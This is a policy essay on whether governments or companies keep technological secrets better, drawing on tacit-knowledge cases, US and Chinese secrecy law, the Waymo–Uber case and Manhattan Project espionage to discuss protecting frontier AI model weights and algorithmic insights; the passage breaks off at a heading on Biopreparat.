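# Whether governments or private firms keep powerful technological secrets better, and what that means for who develops advanced AI first

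## What counts as a technological secret and as keeping one

Some technologies give their holder a large advantage only while rivals lack them, and governments and companies both use secrecy to prolong that advantage. A government can classify information, which legally restricts it to people with clearance and makes disclosing it a crime. A company relies on trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information that the law protects only if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. Whether governments or companies have kept secrets better is a historical question, but much of the recent interest in it comes from people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI).

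On 1 May 2019, the team that runs LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI, published a question there that the researcher Ryan Carey had given them: "Has government or industry had greater past success in maintaining really powerful technological secrets?" The first answers leaned towards government and relied more on argument than on data.

The question matters for AI because keeping secrets can lengthen a developer's lead, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. A follower can shorten that time by doing its own research, buying more computers, or learning what the leader already knows, and secrecy mainly affects the last. A developer can use some of its lead to make its systems safe, but if the lead is short, doing so may let someone else get ahead. Whether state laboratories or companies leak less also matters to anyone with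 a say in where dangerous research happens.

### Existence, plans and know-how

"Technological secret" is a loose term for at least four things: the existence of a project, its leaders' plans, the know-how behind the technology, and any finished object that a thief could copy.

An existence secret is the fact that a project or capability exists. Early in 1968 a Canadian defence research laboratory got a new kind of gas laser to work, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser. The laboratory's work stayed classified for two years. Many groups around the world were trying to build such a laser, but when the Canadians announced theirs early in 1970, nobody else had managed to run one above about half an atmosphere, according to the sociologist Harry Collins. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) reports that the apparatus cost between £500 and £2,000 and that several would fit in one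 room.

An existence secret, the fact that a technology exists or is being developed, leaks through traces such as buildings, purchases and experts who stop attending conferences. Bigger projects leave more of these traces. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov worked out that the Americans were building an atomic bomb when he noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. Learning an existence secret can help a rival a good deal even without technical details, because a rival who knows that something works no longer has to wonder whether to fund an attempt.

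Plans, by contrast, concern what the holder intends to do, such as which weapon to build or which product to release and when. They leak mostly through insiders, people with legitimate access who pass a secret to an outsider, deliberately or not. But a rival who obtains a plan may struggle to tell it from a rumour or a decoy, because intentions change and are easy to fake. Without good information, rivals guess, sometimes wrongly. President Roosevelt gave his first approval to the American bomb programme in October 1941, on the assumption that Nazi Germany would pursue a bomb too. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, points out that at roughly the same time the Germans were deciding against it. Keeping that decision secret did not help the Germans, because the Americans would have had less reason to hurry if they had known.

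A know-how secret is the knowledge needed to reproduce a technology, whether or not outsiders know the technology exists. It leaks through stolen documents, careless talk, staff who change jobs, and products a competitor can take apart. Some of this knowledge hardly leaks even when nobody guards it.

### Tacit knowledge

The chemist Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and do not, or cannot, put into words, so documents do not convey it. When a technology depends on tacit knowledge, stealing the documents is not enough to reproduce it.

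After Canadian researchers announced the TEA laser, journals published very good information on how to build one. But everybody who tried to build one from the articles alone failed, Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire between a large capacitor and the upper electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (it resists a sudden change in current) for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laser had seen the heavy capacitor held up near the electrode in an awkward metal frame. People who had only the circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, the natural place for something heavy. The omission need not have been deliberate, because a circuit diagram doesn't show the length of a wire.

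Iran's engineers had a similar problem with the centrifuges that enrich uranium. They had plenty of information and all the materials, but a significant number of the machines went out of balance and flew apart. The technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, and at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute a drop of sweat is enough to destroy a rotor. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, writes that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work in finding this out.

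Other gaps have lasted far longer than weeks. A group at Moscow State University measured how long a small sapphire cylinder rings after being set vibrating, and Western laboratories could not match the result for about twenty years. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes this only partly to missing tacit knowledge, so the case does not cleanly measure how much such knowledge matters. Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos, the first, had written down, but its first two test devices fizzled. This case is not a clean measure either, because the
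failures could have come from the designers' inexperience or from their use of new materials and a new kind of weapon.

Dennis concludes from the nuclear record that lacking the tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. This protection also weakens over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine. Tacit knowledge also moves with people. Carrigan found that states with successful nuclear programmes sent their own people abroad to train, often officially for civilian energy, and then brought them home. They almost never hired foreign weapons scientists. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United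 States.

A secret known to very few people is hard to steal, but its holder can also easily lose it. The American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and at the height of the Cold War they had around fifty people of that standard. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been uninvented.

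### Copyable objects, and what AI companies have to protect

A copyable object stores the result of the work in a form that anyone can duplicate. One example from before the AI era is the simulation software of the American weapons laboratories. Dennis cites estimates that between 10 and 30 percent of all American nuclear tests served to check that this software predicted detonations correctly. Someone who copied the software would gain part of what the laboratories learned from those tests without having to conduct any.

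In AI, the technology in question is the model. Private firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build today's most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. They make a model from data, algorithms and compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. During training, software runs the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The learned numbers are called the model weights. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training.

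Anyone who copies a model's weights and has the chips to run it can use the model immediately, adapt it and profit from it without doing their own research. Because the weights are files, a firm can keep them on a few guarded servers. This leaves thieves few ways to reach the weights, but one successful theft gets them all. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, calls such a model an open foundation model. Its weights are not secret, but how the developer trained it still can be.

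A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the model file, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Any company that sells access to its model is selling those outputs. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distill American systems.

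The know-how of an AI company consists largely of algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design ideas that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Examples include the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, explains that such insights are harder to guard than weights, partly because they are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads at once. Some would take tens of thousands of lines of code to reproduce, but others, including very valuable ones, fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer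 could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Outsiders can detect some insights as soon as a product is on sale, though a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product.

Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. By a rough calculation, a rival whose methods are *m* months out of date therefore needs about 2^(*m*/8) times the leader's compute for the same result, or twice as much at eight months and eight times as much at two years. A complete leak of the leader's methods would remove that disadvantage. But this rate is an average over a decade of mostly published work, so it doesn't show how much any single idea is worth. An insight may be useful for weeks or for years before others find it independently.

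Stolen weights give a thief one model, which becomes outdated, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The two kinds of theft overlap, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

It is uncertain how far the lessons about tacit knowledge apply to AI. Running a large training project surely involves equivalents of the short wire and the gloves. But an insight that fits in two sentences can be passed on with little practice, and model weights, which are the product of a great deal of skill, can be copied perfectly, unlike a laser or a centrifuge.

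### Who does the keeping

Comparing "government" with "industry" leaves out a third category, private firms working under state secrecy rules. The Canadian defence laboratory was a state body guarding its own work. A software company that relies on contracts, passwords and the civil courts is a firm acting alone, and AI companies mostly belong in this category. A manufacturer that builds a classified aircraft belongs in the third. Shareholders own it and it pays its own staff, but the state decides whom to clear, how to store the drawings and whom to prosecute. The verdict on who keeps secrets better will depend on whether industry or the government gets credit for that aircraft.

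The lines between the three categories are not sharp. American nuclear, chemical and health care companies work under security rules that stop short of making the whole business a state secret. In a separate study of how such rules might apply to AI, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. The three-way division still matters for AI, because a company that accepted state secrecy rules would move into a different category even if its owner stayed the same.

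### What it means to keep a secret better

Four measures are useful here, and they do not always agree.

- **How long the secret held.** The TEA laser stayed hidden for two years, and then its owners chose to reveal it.
- **Against which adversary.** Keeping a recipe from a competitor down the road is not the same achievement as keeping it from a foreign intelligence service. A firm whose secrets no such service ever wanted has not shown that it could protect them.
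- **At what cost to the work.** The United States spends roughly $20 billion a year on classification, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Restricted Data*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. Lost speed may cost more than money. The strictest protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for algorithmic insights includes isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A developer that slows itself down enough in this way can lose the very lead it is protecting.
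- **Whether rivals gained anything by the leak.** The readers of the laser articles had the published design in their hands and still had no laser.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, kept its design from Germany but lost it to the Soviet Union. Even with stolen plans, the Soviet builders needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. If secrecy is judged by which adversaries got the design, the project had one success and one serious failure. The result is open to argument if secrecy is judged by how much the thief gained, because nobody can observe how long the Soviet builders would have needed without the plans.

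Duration is also an imperfect measure of how well a secret was kept, because historians can time a secret only after it has ended. Every count therefore omits the most successful secrets, in both government and industry.

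## The argument from incentives, legal powers and security practice

Those who answered Carey's question in 2019 reasoned from what governments and companies want to protect and what each can do to someone who leaks secrets. Forum team member habryka felt "relatively confident" that governments keep secrets better, but would not put his confidence above 80 percent without hard evidence.

His main reason was that a government can imprison people for revealing its secrets and has police to find them, whereas a company can usually only sue. Suppose an insider would gain *G* from selling a secret, has a probability *p* of being caught, and would lose *L* if caught. Selling is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. Police investigations raise *p*, and the threat of prison raises *L*. A company that steals from a competitor may face nothing worse than damages, which it can budget for.

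habryka saw exceptions. Companies that depend on each other's products can punish a thief by cutting off supplies, and big software companies, which he believed constantly infringe one another's patents, can threaten to start suing. A government may find it harder to punish another government, because it has a whole diplomatic relationship to lose.

Another user, ryan_b, argued that governments also want to keep more things secret. A company guards what makes it money and spends on security in proportion to the profit it expects. Security budgets are easy to cut because their connection to profit is hard to see. A government tends to set up its security rules first and decide later what they cover, so it guards many things with no commercial value, including much that is mundane. Its restrictions commonly last 25 years, which he thought was longer than the average company survives.

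His last premise was that, historically, most powerful secret technologies came from government laboratories or heavily regulated contractors. He allowed that companies might have hidden theirs so well that he hadn't heard of them. A third user, Elizabeth, knew of one small example. A college friend's grandfather, whose business had two employees including his son-in-law, chose to keep his method of making exceptionally smooth ball bearings secret rather than patent it.

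### Hacking, decoys and the cost of checking

habryka was pessimistic about anything on a computer. He estimated that an attacker could break into any particular machine for less than $10 million, given that an unknown flaw in a common operating system sold for about $1 million. Isolating the machine from the internet would not save it, he thought, because the Stuxnet worm had reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no connection to the outside. He concluded that a group of more than 100 people probably cannot keep digital information secret at all.

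Carey rightly called this "a strong claim". The price of a software flaw is only part of the cost of a theft, since the attacker also has to find the right file and get it out unnoticed. More importantly, the claim does not favour governments, because an attacker who can break into any machine can break into a ministry's. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that, according to the indictment, had reached more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The threat of prison was weak in this case too, because American police could not arrest the men while they stayed in China.

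Deception may favour governments more. habryka believed that in war the real plan usually reaches the enemy, but mixed in with false ones. This works if the reports are hard to check. Suppose a spy plane can fly at 10 kilometres and its owner spreads reports of 5, 8 and 15. An enemy who receives all four figures has to study the shape of the wings or guess what the factory can build. False keys to an encrypted file would give little protection, because someone with five possible keys can try them all in moments.

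By this reasoning, decoys would do little to protect model weights. A thief can load the file, test the model on some hard problems and soon know whether it is genuine. A stolen training method is harder to check because the thief has to train a model with it, though a small one may be enough. Decoys are better suited to protecting plans, though mainly for governments. Militaries routinely mislead their enemies, but a publicly traded company that misleads investors about its products risks a fraud case.

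### Doubts about the comparison

Ruby, who also worked on the forum, ended up "uncertain and slightly confused", partly because companies may face more spying. Ruby suggested that Apple must be harder to penetrate than an American military laboratory because so many people would profit from knowing its next product. If so, a company that leaks a little may be protecting its secrets better than a laboratory that hardly anyone is trying to penetrate.

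This is possible, but the number of spies is a poor measure of the danger, because a foreign intelligence service is far more capable than a phone-case maker. The Apple comparison is even weaker for AI, because both commercial rivals and intelligence services target the leading AI companies.

Ruby also doubted how much secrecy contributes. Many technologies, including the atomic bomb, spread slowly because they need money, equipment and experienced people. Ruby supposed that Microsoft and Oracle would not lose much if someone stole their source code, because the thief would still have to sell a better or cheaper product. A company can therefore look good at keeping secrets when its real protection is that copying is difficult, or look careless when it has judged, perhaps correctly, that a leak would do it little harm. We can't infer from either case how it would guard something on the scale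 of a nuclear weapon.

Ruby did think some industrial secrets matter, and cited the dispute over self-driving cars between Uber and Waymo, which grew out of Google. That case is also a good test of the claim that companies can only sue.

### What the American state can do

Under the executive order that governs classification in the United States, officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much its release could damage national security. They can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. If an AI company invents a better training method with its own money, that method is not classified, even if a foreign army would want it.

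The main criminal law is the Espionage Act of 1917, which predates the modern classification system and covers information relating to national defence. Disclosing such information to someone with no right to it can bring up to ten years in prison per offence. Passing it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in a few circumstances, death. A trial can expose the secrets at issue, and some defendants have used this risk to discourage prosecution, a tactic known as graymail. In 1980 Congress set up a procedure that lets judges approve summaries in place of secret documents.

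Nuclear weapons have stricter rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on their design and manufacture is restricted from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working from library books. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so the higher courts never decided whether the Constitution allows such a power.

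The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private work in other fields. If a defence agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret, even if the government funded none of the research. The order lasts a year, and officials can renew it. An inventor who breaks it risks losing the patent and spending up to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. But the system works through patent applications, so it doesn't cover a training method that a company keeps as a trade secret.

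Export controls give officials another form of power over private AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners working for Anthropic inside the United States. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

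A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some approved partners from the rule for Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Officials were reportedly worried about people getting round the models' safeguards and using them for hacking, so the restrictions were not meant to protect Anthropic's know-how. They were also the first known American use of export powers against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and Mondaq's lawyers describe the legal basis as novel. Still, the episode showed that the government can change who inside an AI company may use its best model without classifying anything, and that such an order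 can interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

### What a company can do

A company first protects its secrets with contracts in which staff, suppliers and investors promise confidentiality. If someone breaks that promise or steals a secret, the company can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A judge can order the defendant to stop using the secret and pay damages, and can triple those damages if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary circumstances, the judge can have officers seize the stolen material before the defendant knows about the case.

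These powers have large gaps. A competitor does not violate the Act by taking apart a product it bought or by making the same discovery independently. A judge also cannot use the Act to stop someone from taking a new job merely because of what they know.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, voids almost every clause that forbids an employee to join a competitor. A researcher can leave one laboratory on Friday and start at another on Monday. She must not take files or reveal her old employer's secrets, but she can use her general skill, and it is hard to separate that skill from the secrets. If she remembers that an approach failed, she can save her new employer months of work by not suggesting it, and no outsider would notice.

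However, companies can sometimes get help from the government. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The FBI can therefore search homes, obtain records and make arrests over a secret that belongs to a private company. This means habryka overstates the contrast between prison and lawsuits, at least for theft within reach of American police.

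The Waymo case went through both kinds of court. Waymo accused a former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of taking its secrets and Uber, which had bought his start-up Otto, of using them. The companies settled on the fifth day of the trial in February 2018. Waymo received 0.34 percent of Uber, worth about $244.8 million at Uber's $72 billion valuation, and Uber promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. According to *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet’s Waymo Unit* (Korosec 2018), Uber's chief executive still denied that any trade secrets had reached his company, though he conceded that employees might have left with Google files.

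Waymo had to prove that Uber had stolen its technology and used it in its own cars. A commentator at Fortune (2018) thought that Uber had behaved badly but had probably not done this. Proving it would have been difficult, because it is much easier to show that someone copied files than that an idea in those files ended up in a competitor's car.

The judge also referred the matter to prosecutors, who charged Levandowski with 33 counts in August 2019. He pleaded guilty to one and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, out of a possible ten years, as 9to5Google reported. The court also ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499 and fined him $95,000. The judge let him delay his prison term until the pandemic eased, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it, according to SiliconANGLE (2021).

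Ruby said that $245 million was a large sum but not necessarily more than the technology was worth. Carey replied that a company that loses a $245 million secret and gets $245 million back has lost nothing. On this view, companies mainly need secrecy against thieves who will never pay, such as rivals in China. But Carey added that a company that can lose its technology to a domestic rival can probably lose it to a foreign one too. The case also supports Ruby's other point, because Uber later sold its self-driving group, so whatever Levandowski took from Google did not make Uber a leader in self-driving cars.

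The American rules compare as follows.

| | Government secret | Company trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for an insider | Up to 10 years in prison; up to life or death for passing it to a foreign state | Damages and court orders; up to 10 or 15 years if prosecutors take the case |
| Who investigates | The FBI and the agency's own security staff | The company and its lawyers; the FBI if it agrees to |
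| Someone else discovers it independently | Officials can restrict nuclear data and inventions in patent applications | The company has no claim |
| An employee leaves | The duty of secrecy continues | The duty continues, but in California the employee can join a rival at once |
| How long protection lasts | Often 25 years or more | As long as the secret holds and the company takes reasonable care |

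### Clearances and the NSA after Snowden

Besides punishing leaks, governments try to prevent them by investigating people before giving them access to secrets. American investigators check an applicant's criminal record and finances, may interview friends and relatives, and give polygraph tests for some jobs. A private employer can check references and criminal records but has less access to information and faces more legal limits. A 1988 federal law, for example, forbids most private employers to screen job applicants with polygraphs, and employment law limits a company's ability to reject applicants because of their nationality.

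Vetting did not stop Edward Snowden from leaking secrets of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. In 2013, while he held a clearance and worked for an NSA contractor, he copied a very large number of secret files and gave many of them to journalists. He had been a systems administrator, a job that can give one person access to far more material than they need. That access undid much of the benefit of compartmentalisation, which means dividing a secret so that each person sees only the part they need for their work.

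Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, described the agency's response in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The NSA in effect began treating everyone it had already cleared as a possible risk. It required two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data and other high-risk tasks, and it monitored its staff for unusual behaviour. Independent auditors looked for breaches of the rules.

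Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions can make theft much less likely. If one employee in a thousand would steal a file, and employees are paired at random, only one pair in a million would both be thieves. Real pairs are less safe than that, since a thief may recruit a friend, or the second person may approve requests without reading them. The calculation also covers only actions that need approval, so it doesn't apply to an engineer who memorizes a two-sentence idea and leaves with it.

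None of the changes Neuberger described requires the powers of a state. An AI company could require two signatures to copy its weights, log what its staff do and hire auditors. The NSA's advantage here comes from spending money and accepting delay, and it acted after one of the largest leaks in its history. How much credit AI companies get for doing the same should depend on their security record.

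The state's vetting system would also cause severe problems in AI. Background checks can take months or years, and in 2018 the backlog of American investigations passed 700,000. AI Frontiers reports that, by some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers come originally from China. A government project might therefore be unable to clear many of the people it most wanted, and others might refuse to join. Ruby suspected that industry had an advantage in general competence, partly because American government jobs paid poorly and carried little prestige. Dean Ball, a policy researcher interviewed by AI Frontiers, predicted that top engineers told to move to a remote site would join a start-up instead.

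### Who has to talk

Companies cannot keep everything secret, because they need customers, investors and researchers. Once a company sells access to a model, competitors can study and distill it. To raise money, a company has to persuade investors that it has something valuable. Researchers often want to publish, since papers build their reputations, and a laboratory that forbids publication may lose candidates to one that allows it.

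A company listed on an American stock exchange must also describe its business and risks in regular public filings. Since late 2023 it has generally had to report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack matters to investors. New AI laws add further reporting duties. The required disclosures reveal more about a company's existence, plans and troubles than about its know-how. A filing can give the size of a research budget without describing any experiments, and companies can often black out sensitive terms in the contracts they file.

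Governments have no product to sell, but they often have to share secrets with legislators. American presidents must keep the intelligence committees of Congress "fully and currently informed", although they can limit briefings on the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. For some secret defence programmes, officials brief only a handful of senior members. Members of Congress can see classified material because of the office they hold, without the background investigation that their staff need. Briefing fewer members helps protect a secret, but it also weakens oversight.

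Governments also share secrets with allies. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exchange intercepted communications, so a failure in one country can expose all five. The files Snowden took while working for the US National Security Agency included many from its British counterpart. Governments reveal some secrets deliberately, because a weapon cannot deter adversaries who don't know it exists.

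The number of insiders may be the state's largest weakness. In the late 2010s about four million people held or were eligible for an American security clearance, more than a million of them at Top Secret level. Most could see only a tiny part of the classified material, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people knew any one secret. But it is a result of classifying mundane material, a habit that ryan_b counted in the government's favour. An agency that does this has to clear more people to handle the material, and those people learn to take the markings less seriously. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified" in the 1971 Supreme Court case over the Pentagon Papers.

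### China and the control of company staff

In China the state can directly restrict a private company's employees. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that government agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. China had long applied such rules to certain academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) points out that the focus on AI and the extension to private firms were new. It remained unclear whether seniority or type of work determined who needed approval.

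In April, Chinese officials told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and headquartered in Singapore, and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China. By late September, according to Bloomberg's sources in Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. Executives who travel while their families stay in China have a strong reason to return.

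A published rule now gives part of this policy a clearer legal footing. From 15 September 2026, Chinese ministries can bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger "national industrial security or technological security" (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, translated by Sinocism, 2026). The article sets no time limit for such a ban, though it does for several others. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can withhold this information if disclosure might affect national security. The rule requires a violation, so it is narrower than the reported practice of making researchers ask before every trip. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how widely officials apply the rule only from actual cases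 (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

Chinese officials are also moving to control the technology itself. A draft list of restricted exports would cover model weights and source code above certain thresholds, including models with at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) trained on data that the state considers important. It would exempt open-source technology that is already public, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October 2026, while officials collect comments on the draft.

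American officials have no comparable routine power over an AI researcher's personal travel. They can punish her for giving controlled technology to foreigners, but they generally cannot make her ask permission to leave the country. The Chinese approach is well suited to protecting tacit knowledge, which people take with them when they leave. It does much less to stop hackers, and it does not prevent a researcher from moving between two companies in Beijing. It may also drive people away. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, and Bloomberg's report suggested that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before they know anything worth protecting.

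### How much of the case for governments survives

The claim that states can punish more severely is correct, and it matters most for knowledge in people's heads. An engineer who sells a valuable method from memory may never trigger an alarm, so fear of prison is one of the few things that can deter her. The Economic Espionage Act gives American companies some of the same deterrent, but only if they notice the theft and prosecutors can prove it. Punishment does far less to protect model weights, because a thief in another country may be beyond arrest and a conviction does not bring back a file that others have copied. Good security protects weights better than severe punishment does, and a rich company can buy good security.

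ryan_b is also right that governments guard things without commercial value, but this has limited relevance to frontier AI, which is worth a great deal to its owners. The stronger part of ryan_b's argument concerns how much a company will spend on security. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and the rest of the country $20 billion. A developer that considers only its own loss will spend as if $1 billion were at stake. A government has reason to count all $21 billion, though it may not spend its security budget well. The gap between the developer's loss and the total should grow as stolen models become more dangerous.

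The historical premise applies least well to AI. Private companies are developing frontier AI, mostly outside the classification system, whereas most powerful secret technologies may have begun under state authority. To get its usual advantages, a government would have to bring those companies under its rules, and it would then take on the slow clearances and recruiting problems. It would also start late, since it cannot make secret again what the companies have already published or what their former employees know.

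Governments have an advantage in principle at hiding a project's existence and plans, because they do not need customers and can lie to rivals without defrauding shareholders. That advantage is smaller if the project needs thousands of staff or funding from a legislature. habryka's figure of 80 percent seems reasonable for a small military programme whose staff the state can vet and prosecute. The arguments about incentives and law justify less confidence for a large AI project that hires from the open market.

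## Historical cases of state and company secrets

We can check these arguments about prison and profit against what happened to actual secrets. Eight cases have enough evidence to compare. Governments held four of the secrets and companies held two. In the other two, a company had knowledge that a government wanted to protect. For each case, we ask what was secret, how many people knew, how long it stayed secret, who obtained it and how, and what they gained.

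### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, had to hide an organisation about as large as the American car industry. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes that it employed just over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and about 500,000 in total because so many left over bad conditions. Most workers knew only their own task. When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Americans were astounded to learn that the organisation existed, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

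Keeping the Manhattan Project secret took constant work. Its official history records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk and other leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. The official historians thought people had kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, so the threat of prison, which habryka emphasizes, explains only part of the project's success at keeping its secret.

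Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but American authorities caught most of the spies quickly and none got inside the Manhattan Project, according to a Department of Energy history. German physicists heard rumours and suspected that a bomb project existed.

The Soviet Union did far better. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of a secret British report on how to build an atomic bomb. By early 1942, before Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, Soviet intelligence knew that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on one.

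In 1940 Soviet physicists concluded that a nuclear reactor would need enriched uranium, which they didn't have. But they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet physicists looked again and almost immediately found a better arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice. They had needed only to hear that others thought such a reactor possible. They also learned from the same reports that reactors make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb.

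Spies inside Los Alamos gave the Soviets details of the bomb itself. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall each described the implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied information on the explosive lenses that shape the blast. Having two sources for the design reassured the Soviets that it was not American disinformation, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what the atomic spies imply for AI. An enemy with two independent spies can compare their reports, which is a weakness in habryka's idea of hiding the truth among decoys.

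Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's staff, but a disproportionate number of them were senior. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's officers tapped telephones and read mail but caught no spy at Los Alamos. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, split the job of finding spies. Groves also worried a good deal that Congress might cut off the money if it learned how much he was spending.

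The spies' motives also made punishment a poor deterrent. Someone who believes that sharing a secret will prevent a war will accept risks that would deter someone who only wants money. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better, and some spies were disgusted even by offers to pay for their time. The Soviet Union was also an American ally during World War II, and the United States was openly sending it industrial information.

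Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme. David Holloway, who wrote a detailed history of the programme, thought the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, instead of in 1949, a saving of two or three years. Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, considers it an open question whether spying saved any time, since the Soviets laboriously checked everything the spies sent.

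Gordin's doubt seems too strong. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues, and the spies had corrected a specific mistake about reactors. One to three years is a reasonable range, though it rests on judgement about what would have happened without the spying. Even Gordin accepts that the Soviets gained certainty, which matters to a government deciding how much to spend.

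In August 1945 Groves deliberately gave away some know-how in the Smyth Report, a public account of the Manhattan Project, partly to make clear what its former employees could and could not discuss. The first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors removed that sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

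The effect of keeping smaller discoveries secret is harder to judge. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite was a good moderator. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and never corrected the mistake, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. It is unclear how much Szilard's secrecy mattered, because Soviet physicists had published the correct properties of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently missed the article.

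### Biopreparat

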